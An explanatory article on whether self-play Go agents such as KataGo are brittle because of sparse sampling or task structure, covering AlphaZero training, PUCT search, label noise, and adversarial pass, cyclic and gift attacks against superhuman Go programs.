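# Sampling versus task structure as explanations for the brittleness of self-play game agents

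## How self-play agents learn and choose moves

In self-play, a game-playing agent learns from games against copies of itself. This method needs the rules of the game but no human examples, and it has produced players far stronger than any person at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

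Agents of this type are also brittle, failing in positions or against opponents that a much weaker player handles correctly. In 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated the open-source Go program KataGo, which is stronger than AlphaGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) traces such wins to KataGo's misjudgment of large rings of stones.

A superhuman agent may fail at something a novice can do because its training supplied too few examples, or because the task is hard for this kind of learner however many examples it gets. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the agent generates its own examples. If it plays some type of position badly, it may also avoid such positions, and the few games that do reach them may end with misleading results. This section therefore starts with how training works.

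### The training loop

Most of the agents in dispute follow AlphaZero, the general-purpose successor to AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a board position $s$ as input and produces two outputs. The first is a list of probabilities $p$ over the possible moves, and the second is a single number $v$ that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parts that produce these outputs are called the policy network and the value network, though they are usually two heads of one network and share most of its weights.

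To make training data, the agent plays whole games against itself. Before each move it runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead that uses a fixed number of visits to explore the moves the networks rate highly. Each visit examines one more position, and AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training. The search turns its visit counts into a new list of probabilities, $\pi$, so a move with 400 of the 800 visits gets 0.5. The agent picks its move from $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules determine its result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1. The agent then stores every position from the game with its own $\pi$ and the final result from the perspective of the player to move.

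Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the result of the game, and the logarithmic term pulls the policy towards the visit counts. The updated network plays the next batch of games. In Go, AlphaZero's training ran through 21 million of them.

The loop works because the search plays better than the policy alone. Suppose the policy gives a move a 10% chance, and the search finds that it leads to good positions. The move might then receive 60% of the visits. The policy trains towards 60%, and the next search of a similar position starts from the updated policy. The opponent improves at the same pace, so it always matches the agent's level. After enough rounds, the policy is strong even without search. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*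 (2022), KataGo's policy network alone is competitive with top professionals.

Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, note that the search improves the policy only as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. If the value network is badly wrong, training on the visit counts can reproduce that error in the policy. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) adds that AlphaZero does not guarantee any improvement when the search makes few visits.

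### How the search divides its visits

Older chess programs tried to consider every move, because a harmless-looking move can set up a dangerous attack. MCTS samples moves instead. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, says this shocked researchers used to exhaustive look-ahead, because the new method was "deliberately missing moves". Using MCTS, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it beat.

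A formula that researchers call PUCT decides where each visit goes. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest score until it reaches a position not yet in its tree:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after move $a$. $P(a)$ is the move's prior, the probability the policy network gave it before any search. $N(a)$ is the number of visits the move has received, $N$ is the total for all the moves available at that point, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. KataGo's creator, David Wu, set it to 1.1 in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

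Suppose a position has only two moves and the search has visited it 100 times. The policy gives move A a much higher probability than move B. The search has tried move B only once, and the value network gave the resulting position a low value.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value $Q$ | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Prior $P$ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Visits so far | 99 | 1 |
| Exploration term | 1.1 × 0.95 × 10 / 100 = 0.105 | 1.1 × 0.05 × 10 / 2 = 0.275 |
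| Score | 0.205 | 0.075 |

The next visit goes to A. B's exploration term grows as total visits rise, and if A's average stays at 0.10, B gets its second visit when the total reaches 188, well within a budget of 800. If B's prior were 0.005 instead of 0.05, B would not get its second visit until the total was near 12,700. An 800-visit search would then miss B if it were the only winning move and its merit showed only several moves later.

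Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel out over a large set of positions, but this works only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If the value network overrates the same doomed group in every position the search reaches, the average is as wrong as the individual estimates.

### Where sampling enters

The current policy determines which positions reach the training data. Self-play games begin from the opening position, and Trudeau and Bowling observe that AlphaZero chooses its moves at random, in proportion to visits, only near the start of a game. Later it plays the most-visited move. A legal position that both copies of the agent avoid may therefore never turn up, even over millions of games. Spreading the games more widely does not solve this by itself, because most legal positions are nonsensical. *The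 Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a narrow set of positions may miss important ones, while with a broad, uninformed set most of the training goes to irrelevant ones.

KataGo's training was designed to add more variety than AlphaZero's. Wu had 5% of games start with extra free moves for Black and another 5% branch off into unusual openings. In 2.5% of positions, the program also tried an alternative move. It usually drew that move from the policy and chose uniformly among the legal moves only one time in twenty, so about one position in 800 got a completely random move. Building some of the positions where these agents fail takes a plan with dozens of odd moves in a row, far more than the single odd move that this method adds.

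Lopsided positions are scarce for a different reason. AlphaGo Zero resigned once its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, so its data included no later positions from those games. KataGo plays its games to the end, but when the losing side's estimated chance has stayed under 5% for five turns, it records fewer of the positions, down to about one in ten. Leaving out these positions is sensible if the estimate is right, but if it is wrong, they are the ones that could have corrected it.

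Inside the search, the prior determines which moves get visits, as the example with move B showed. AlphaZero's designers knew the danger and mixed random noise into the priors at the root of the search, the position actually on the board. In KataGo the noise makes up a quarter of the prior. Wu found in informal tests that this could still fail: noise would bring a good move its first visit, the first evaluation would come out negative, and the search would drop the move. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on any root move that has received at least one, equal to

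$$\sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

For move B above, with a prior of 0.05 and 100 total visits, this comes to 3.2, so B would get four visits instead of the one it got under plain PUCT. The program later removes the forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out well.

These effects reinforce each other. A move with a tiny prior gets few visits, so training keeps its prior tiny. The agent then seldom plays the move, and the value network gets little training on the positions that follow it.

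### Why the labels are noisy

A label is the answer a network trains to reproduce. For the value network, the label on every position is the final result of the game, which depends on everything both players did after that position. If Black holds a won position at move 60 but blunders at move 150 and loses, the training data records the position at move 60 as a loss for Black.

*A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to games with continuous actions, describes the full-game result as an "unbiased, but high-variance signal". Unbiased here means correct on average about how the current agent fares from that position, which can differ from who would win with perfect play. If Black has a theoretical win that the current agent converts seven times in ten, seven labels are +1 and three are −1, and the estimate that minimises the squared error is their average, 0.4. With a hundred independent games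 from such positions, the average is typically off by about 0.09. With four games it is typically off by about 0.46, which is enough to make White look like the favourite. Estimates for rare positions are therefore less reliable, because the agent has few examples of them and the labels are too noisy for a small number to be enough.

Self-play also produces far fewer game results than training positions. KataGo's main run in 2019 produced 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions per game, and all the positions from a game share its result as their label. In a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, a website about Go, Wu said that the part of the network that predicts the winner learns slowly and noisily for this reason, while the part that proposes moves gets feedback throughout the game.

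Some wrong labels do not average out. For example, a correct attack might capture a group of stones, but if neither copy of the agent knows the attack, the group survives and its owner wins. The resulting label wrongly indicates that the group was safe, and more such games would add more labels with the same error.

Other training targets can reduce the noise. Wu had KataGo predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner, so that an error about one corner produces a correction in that corner. In a shorter test run without these targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Boige and colleagues dropped the final result as the label and trained each position's value on the network's own estimates one move later. On Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where perfect solvers exist, their method gave more accurate values than their AlphaZero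 baseline. It also explores differently and uses no tree search in training, so the change in labels may not explain all of the improvement.

### The Go needed to follow the argument

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, or passing. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group along these lines are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it, removing all its stones from the board.

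An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured because, according to the American Go Association's *Rules of Go*, the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone in either one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. A false eye looks like an eye but does not work as one, because the stones around it are not all connected and the opponent can capture some of them separately. Wu gives the players' rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it.

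A capturing race arises when two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and each can survive only by capturing the other. In the simplest case, players can predict the winner by counting each group's liberties. If Black's group has four liberties and White's has five, with none in common, White wins the race even if Black moves first. Real races are more complicated because the groups may share liberties, one may have an eye, and a third group may be involved. A player who miscounts by one can lose dozens of stones.

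A cyclic group is a connected group that forms a large ring, usually around some enemy stones. It obeys the same rules as any other group, but habits from ordinary shapes can mislead. For instance, the rule of thumb for false eyes fails in a shape that players call the two-headed dragon. Both eyes look false, but the group lives because the stones around each eye connect the long way round the ring. Wu remarks that people also find this odd at first, but learn it quickly once someone explains it.

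People and programs also differ in when they learn ladders, which are chains of forced moves that chase a group across the board. Beginners learn them in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late in training, well after subtler skills.

After one player captures a single stone, the other could often recapture at once and restore the earlier position. The ko rule stops this from repeating forever. The superko rule is broader. Its positional form bans any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board, while its situational form bans such a move only if the same player would be next to move as before. John Tromp's page *The game of Go* sets out the Tromp-Taylor rules, which most programs use. The game ends after two passes in a row, and each player scores their own stones plus the empty points that only their stones border. People normally agree at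 the end on which stones could not avoid capture and remove them, but the basic Tromp-Taylor rules count every stone still on the board.

### Three explanations

The sampling explanation is that agents fail because training rarely shows the relevant positions or opponents, or because search rarely tries the relevant moves. The task-structure explanation is that the correct rule of play is hard for this kind of agent to learn even with plenty of data. The architecture explanation is that the network's design favours a shortcut that is right in most positions and wrong in some.

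In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) argue for task structure using Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps that can be solved with a short calculation. They accept that noisy labels do harm but attribute the main difficulty to a "representational bottleneck", meaning that generic networks struggle to learn parity (whether a count is odd or even), which perfect play at Nim requires. Wu attributes the problem with the ring-shaped groups in Go partly to training data, since such groups are very rare in self-play, and partly to the network extending patterns from ordinary groups to rings, which are different.

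Such a mixture is quite possible, because the causes can reinforce one another. While rings are rare, a shortcut that fails only on rings has almost no effect on the agent's results, so training does little to replace it. If the network cannot learn a rule, both copies of the agent play the positions that depend on it more or less at random. The results of those games are poor training labels, and the policy gives the search no useful guidance. The agent then appears to have seen too few of these positions, even though the original problem was the network's inability to learn the rule.

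## How superhuman Go programs have been beaten

The clearest evidence of brittleness in Go comes from programs that learned to beat KataGo and little else. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained two of them for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Each is an adversary, an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called its victim. One adversary wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The other wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any person.

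### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of through self-play. They trained it only on positions where it was the adversary's turn to move, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary's own network started from random weights and was small, needing about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

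The search had to change too. In ordinary self-play, MCTS predicts the opponent's replies with the agent's own policy network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of the agent. The adversary's search used PUCT for its own moves, but at KataGo's turns it sampled a reply from KataGo's policy network. Suppose the adversary, playing White, has a trap that works only if KataGo ignores a threat. An ordinary search would have Black answer the threat, so it would reject the plan. If KataGo's policy network ignores the threat nine times in ten, the trap will work in about nine tenths of the lines the adversary's search tries.

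This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays straight from its policy network, because searching can change its move. The team tried running a full KataGo search for every predicted reply, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they mostly predicted replies from the policy network alone.

An adversary starting from random weights would lose every game to KataGo and might learn nothing. The team therefore began with early, weak KataGo networks and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. For the second adversary, they then raised the strongest network's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who owns each point, also let the adversary learn from games it lost.

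Training the strongest KataGo network of the time took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor). The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of that. The second took 2,223, or 14.0%, though it played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. Most of its compute went to running KataGo's own long searches. Its results against people rule out the possibility that it had simply found a way to become good at Go with less compute, which the 14% figure alone would leave open.

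### The pass attack

The first adversary claims one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. KataGo is far ahead by a human count, and it passes. The adversary then passes too, ending the game. Tromp-Taylor rules leave the scattered stones on the board, so the empty points around them don't count as KataGo's territory, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner. This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

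Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that human players would remove the stray stones as dead before counting, and that KataGo wins by that realistic standard. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style passing. Both points are fair, since the attack reveals little about how well KataGo understands which stones are alive, but KataGo did lose under the rules it was set to play.

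KataGo's forecasts were also badly wrong. After its last move in each of 250 games, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it lost 247 of them. Its predicted scores were typically off by more than 220 points, while the adversary's much smaller network, which had trained on thousands of such games, was typically within two points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a neural network can judge these positions, and suggest that KataGo failed because the positions look so unlike those in its self-play games. For this attack, these results are good evidence for the sampling explanation.

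The weakness is also easy to remove. An older KataGo network playing without search lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random, but it became much harder to beat when it searched with four visits. The trained adversary could no longer exploit the newest network once that network used 32 visits. The team also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while any legal move remains outside territory that is certainly its own. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the adversary.

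### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule switched on. It learned a different strategy that also works with the rule off. With KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games without the rule and 95.7% of 1,052 games with it. The team estimates that KataGo overtakes the best human players at around 128 visits. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used far more visits than 4,096.

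A Go expert on the team analysed one typical game in detail. The adversary played White and KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening moves are poor, and before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 White begins building a small square group in one quarter of the board, which any experienced player would consider dead. Elsewhere White stays near the edges, on the second and third lines, and lets Black take the centre. The expert suspects that this helps White later, because Black is then so strong in the centre that KataGo does not answer White's moves there.

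From move 74, White uses the "dead" stones to help surround the black stones around them, a process that takes more than 100 moves. By now those black stones have joined into a ring, with white stones both inside and outside it. To survive, the ring needs two eyes, a way out or the capture of one of the groups enclosing it.

Until move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 ended its last chance to save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not recover.

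KataGo's value estimates show that its error lasts for many moves. In games it loses, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Averaging these estimates during search cannot remove such a consistent error.

The expert studied ten games that KataGo won, and each contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but blundered. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that would also be natural for tidying up a won game. A KataGo win is therefore weak evidence that it had detected the threat.

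Partway through training, before it turned to rings, the adversary was beating KataGo's policy network by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, often with no ring involved. It surrounded them with ko fights and single stones that KataGo could have captured. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary began to beat KataGo with search only towards the end of training, after it had turned to rings and when it was setting traps that took more moves to play out. An explanation that applies only to rings is therefore incomplete, because KataGo's network without search also misjudges some ordinary large groups.

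### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In those games its search still used KataGo's policy network to predict human replies, which may have lost it some games. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

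The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Losing to a player that amateurs can beat is a sign that KataGo is brittle, whereas losing to a player stronger than itself would only have shown that it was not perfect.

People can carry out the cyclic attack too. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

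Pelrine then won while giving JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones, placed on the board before play starts. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many holes at move 141, and the program could easily have saved itself by making a live group inside or capturing key stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

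In each game, Pelrine built a small group for the program to surround, then surrounded the resulting ring. The attacker must make the capture certain before the program responds, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Because the plan works from many starting points and with different moves, the weakness cannot depend on one exact arrangement of stones. But the plan does need room, and on boards smaller than 12×12, the adversary built no rings and won no games.

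### The same flaw in other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs built on the AlphaZero method. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 search visits per move, and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo, also using 80,000 visits, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

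Though low, these win rates are far above what a 17-kyu player would normally achieve against such programs, which is practically zero. Even on the generous assumption that the adversary could win one game in a thousand by ordinary play, its chance of winning five or more of 142 games would be about one in two million, and its chance of winning eight or more of 132 would be far smaller. The wins must therefore come from a weakness that these programs share with KataGo.

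The rates also understate how serious that weakness is. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves it had not predicted. Pelrine, who could adapt, beat Leela Zero at a higher search setting. Other players have since used the attack successfully against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The attack also works against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the flaw cannot lie only in KataGo's weights or in training features that Wu added and the other programs lack. But all three programs learned from self-play and use similar networks, so the sampling, task-structure and architecture explanations would each predict that they share the flaw.

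### Errors one or two stones away from normal play

The cyclic attack takes well over 100 moves to set up. Lan and colleagues looked for mistakes in positions much closer to ordinary games. They took a position from a real game, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program still played sensibly. When they added one stone, the other side passed, so the same player was still to move. When they added two, they used one of each colour.

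KataGo, with 800 visits per move, served as an "examiner" to check that the extra stones were irrelevant. The stones had to lie inside one side's territory, each had to be worth no more than a pass, and the examiner's estimate of the winning chances could change by at most 10 percentage points. Because the examiner might share the flaw under test, it had to consider the best move from the original position before giving its assessment.

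An alteration counted as a success if the program's estimated chance of winning became wrong by at least 50 points, or if the program switched to a move that lowered its real chances by at least that much even though the original best move was still good. The table gives the results for KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, with up to two added stones.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games with a badly wrong estimate | Games with a losing move |
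|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

In one example, KataGo was about to capture a group of white stones. After Lan and colleagues added two stones far away, it saved four of its own stones instead, even with 50 search visits. Its policy network now gave the capture such a low prior that the search did not reveal how good the move was.

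A game counts as a success if the method finds a single failure among the altered positions, and there were about 600,000 to try in an average game. KataGo may therefore handle nearly all of the altered positions correctly even when the success rate is 68%.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When shown the original best move, they could confirm every error made by a network playing alone, but only 70% of those made with search. Some of the remaining errors may be too subtle to count as brittleness, since a much weaker player would not clearly have done better.

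Lan and colleagues traced many of the failures to the move history, which the network receives along with the board. The programs rely heavily on the last move. When the researchers reordered the history so that a different move came last, and averaged the two sets of move probabilities, the success rate of attacks that add a single stone fell from 84% to 58% against the network alone. This fits a sampling explanation. In self-play the last move is nearly always purposeful and often needs an answer, so a network that gives it heavy weight will do well in training.

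Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot steer a real game into these positions. Their results show that errors lie close to normal positions, but give little evidence of how often an opponent could exploit them.

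They also found this type of error in NoGo, a relative of Go in which players may not capture. Their agent's network beat a conventional search program in all 1,000 games between them. But in half of 20 self-play games, adding stones made the network choose a losing move that the weaker program could recognise as a mistake.

### What Shin Jinseo's victory measured

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier without a handicap, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong to call Shin the first human to defeat it. The article's headline also omits the handicap. Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, a report for the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, more carefully describes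 Shin as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game and mentions the handicap.

The time limits favoured Shin too. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), Shin began the third game with an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning. Shin won that game by 11.5 points.

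By these figures, KataGo made up roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. It may not have outplayed Shin by that much, since a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety. The match is still a useful measure of KataGo's ordinary strength, and it suggests that KataGo is about two stones stronger than the best human player under these time limits. Guancha also cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which considered the wins significant because KataGo had previously dominated professionals at this handicap.

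Shin won with sound, conventional Go. In the second game, Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, Shin planned to avoid fights and hold on to territory, and Guancha described the game as a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle. Shin needed two extra stones to win, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, beat a version of KataGo after giving it nine. Shin's wins are not evidence of brittleness, because neither depended on KataGo mishandling something a beginner would get right, and they also don't show that KataGo has become better at judging rings.

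## The case that self-play samples too little

Wu estimates that large rings of stones that an opponent could capture probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games of Go. Wu did not count them, but says that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play and usually makes the news among Go fans. The estimate leaves out large rings that are already safe for some other reason, and small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, which are extremely common.

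KataGo's later training gives the estimate some indirect support. After Wu started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, the network's evaluation of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu infers that ring positions had been much rarer than that in earlier self-play.

If so, a network can keep a wrong rule about rings because the rule almost never hurts its results. The sampling explanation also applies to opponents, since a copy of the agent cannot exploit a mistake that it also makes.

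### What a rare mistake costs in training

Training reduces the average error, so a mistake counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose the value network gives an estimate $v$ for some type of position where the average result is really $m$. If these positions make up a fraction $f$ of the training data, the mistake raises the average squared error by

$$f\,(v - m)^2$$

Suppose a vulnerable ring appears in 0.1% of games and is on the board for a quarter of each, so $f$ is 0.00025. Suppose also that the network is 99% sure the ring's owner will win ($v = 0.98$), when the owner in fact loses 99% of the time ($m = -0.98$). This almost total error adds only 0.00096 to the average. Misjudging the chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points in every other position would add about as much. Correcting the error about rings would therefore reduce the average by about the same amount as a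 slight improvement in the network's general judgement.

The actual penalty is probably smaller, because self-play tends to label a ring as safe when neither copy has learned to attack it. If the ring's owner wins four games in five, $m$ is 0.6 and the mistake adds 0.000036, equivalent to an error of 0.3 percentage points everywhere else.

KataGo learns from a sliding window of recent data, so a rare position that has come up many times over a whole training run may still be scarce in the data it is learning from. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the 2022 network that lost to the original cyclic adversary. Its training had produced 2.9 billion positions, but the window by then held about 68 million. At 57 positions per game, the ratio from KataGo's 2019 run, the window would cover 1.2 million games, of which at most about 1,200 would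 contain a vulnerable ring.

Those games would also differ greatly. Wu lists about ten questions that affect a fight over a ring, such as how big the ring is, whether it has an eye, whether the group inside is alive, and whether a ko is involved. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, which leaves roughly one game for each. Coverage would be uneven because some combinations are much more common than others, and each game gives only one noisy result.

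Direct evidence that frequency governs what these agents learn also comes from *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024). The frequency of positions in AlphaZero's games follows Zipf's law, falling as a power of rank. In the simplest case, the thousandth most common position appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. The agents reduced their errors on the most common positions first, even though these were harder to model. In games where some endgame positions were unusually common, larger networks tended to perform worse, because they fit those positions more closely and the more important early ones less well.

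These results fit Wu's argument well, since they suggest that training prioritizes frequent positions even where this harms play. But Neumann and Gros ranked individual positions, not types of position. A network can evaluate a position it has never seen if a rule it learned elsewhere applies, so we cannot infer how it will handle a rare type from the order in which it learns common positions.

### The gift attack

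A different weakness supports the sampling explanation more clearly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had by then been trained on ring positions for a year. To encourage a new strategy, they started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. The new adversary took 6% as much compute to train as the KataGo network, and won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits per move. The team estimates that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

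The adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones, in a pattern Go players call "sending two, returning one". The simplest form involves three neighbouring points in a line, next to a black group that should be dead. KataGo is White and has a stone on the middle point.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | White | empty |
| White plays on the left | White | White | empty |
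| Black plays on the right and captures two stones | empty | empty | Black |
| White retakes in the middle and captures one stone | empty | White | empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so the positional superko rule forbids White's final move. White must play elsewhere, and Black uses the extra turn to secure the key point. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the research by the non-profit institute FAR.AI, describes how this brings Black's whole group back to life and reverses the game. White could have avoided this by playing on the right at the start, which would have connected the middle stone to safety.

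The exact form of the rule matters because situational superko would allow White to retake. White was to move in the first row, but Black would be to move after the last one.

Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would not help White even without a superko rule. The exchange would restore the board with Black to move, as if White had passed. A wasted move is harmless when White is far ahead and nothing is urgent, which may be why KataGo doesn't rate it as a mistake. The network receives an input marking the moves that superko currently forbids, but the ban on retaking takes effect only after Black's capture, so the network has to predict the ban to avoid the gift.

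Wu found that changing the superko setting did not change the raw network's predictions in these positions. Wu estimates that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape is reasonably common in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order, so superko does not apply and the gift does no harm. The training data therefore included plenty of these shapes, and nearly all of them were safe. Wu's best guess is that the network generalized from the safe cases to the few where the rule reverses the result.

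People can exploit the weakness too. FAR.AI's website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which a human expert, playing White, prepared several places where KataGo might offer a gift. KataGo first offered one on move 177, but White did not take it immediately because KataGo was threatening to capture four stones elsewhere. Answering a threat would change the rest of the board, so retaking would no longer repeat an earlier position. White kept such threats to a minimum and revived one dead group after a gift on move 193. Another gift, on move 215, revived White's largest dead group and completed the reversal.

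After the team reported the weakness, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. Wu then added examples of such positions to KataGo's training, and the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The drop in its win rate from 91% to 0% is good evidence that missing examples caused this failure, although a newly trained adversary might find a variant of the attack that still works.

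### Why playing against a copy should work

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the result that perfect play guarantees, whatever the opponent does. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in such games if both players can see everything, as in Go and chess.

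Suppose an agent keeps a separate estimate for every position. One move from the end, it can try each move and see who wins. It can use those results to judge the positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the opening. This works only if the agent keeps trying moves it currently rates as bad. If it wrongly rates a winning move as bad and never tries it again, the estimate for that position stays wrong, and the error can spread to every position that leads there.

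A self-play agent also needs to learn far more than its own games require. In a game that lasts ten moves with ten choices at each, two copies that have settled on one move in each position keep repeating the same game and see only the ten positions in which they have to move. To be safe against every opponent, the first player needs an answer to all ten choices on each of the other side's five turns, which gives 100,000 different games. Self-play agents randomise some of their moves and so see more than one game, but their training still concentrates on the moves their copies tend to play.

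A neural network can also lose a skill it no longer practises, because learning about one position changes its estimates for others. The 68 million positions in KataGo's training window were only 2.3% of all the positions its training had produced. Positions that require a skill have to keep occurring in self-play to stay in the training data, and they will stop occurring once both copies of the agent avoid them.

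### How strategies can go round in circles

Self-play can fail even if the agent always learns to beat its latest opponent. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent might start by always choosing rock. The second version learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but after three rounds of training the agent has returned to its original strategy.

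This happens because the game is non-transitive: paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors does not beat rock. As *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains, self-play relies on the assumption that an agent able to beat its latest predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in a non-transitive game. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each new version learns to beat the whole mix of past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix then approaches equal shares of the three moves, which no opponent can beat on average.

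Such cycles are avoidable in Go. Because both players see the whole board, each side has a fixed strategy that guarantees at least the result of perfect play, whereas any fixed move in rock-paper-scissors loses to another. Cycles can still form among imperfect players. For example, the cyclic adversary beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, who beat the adversary.

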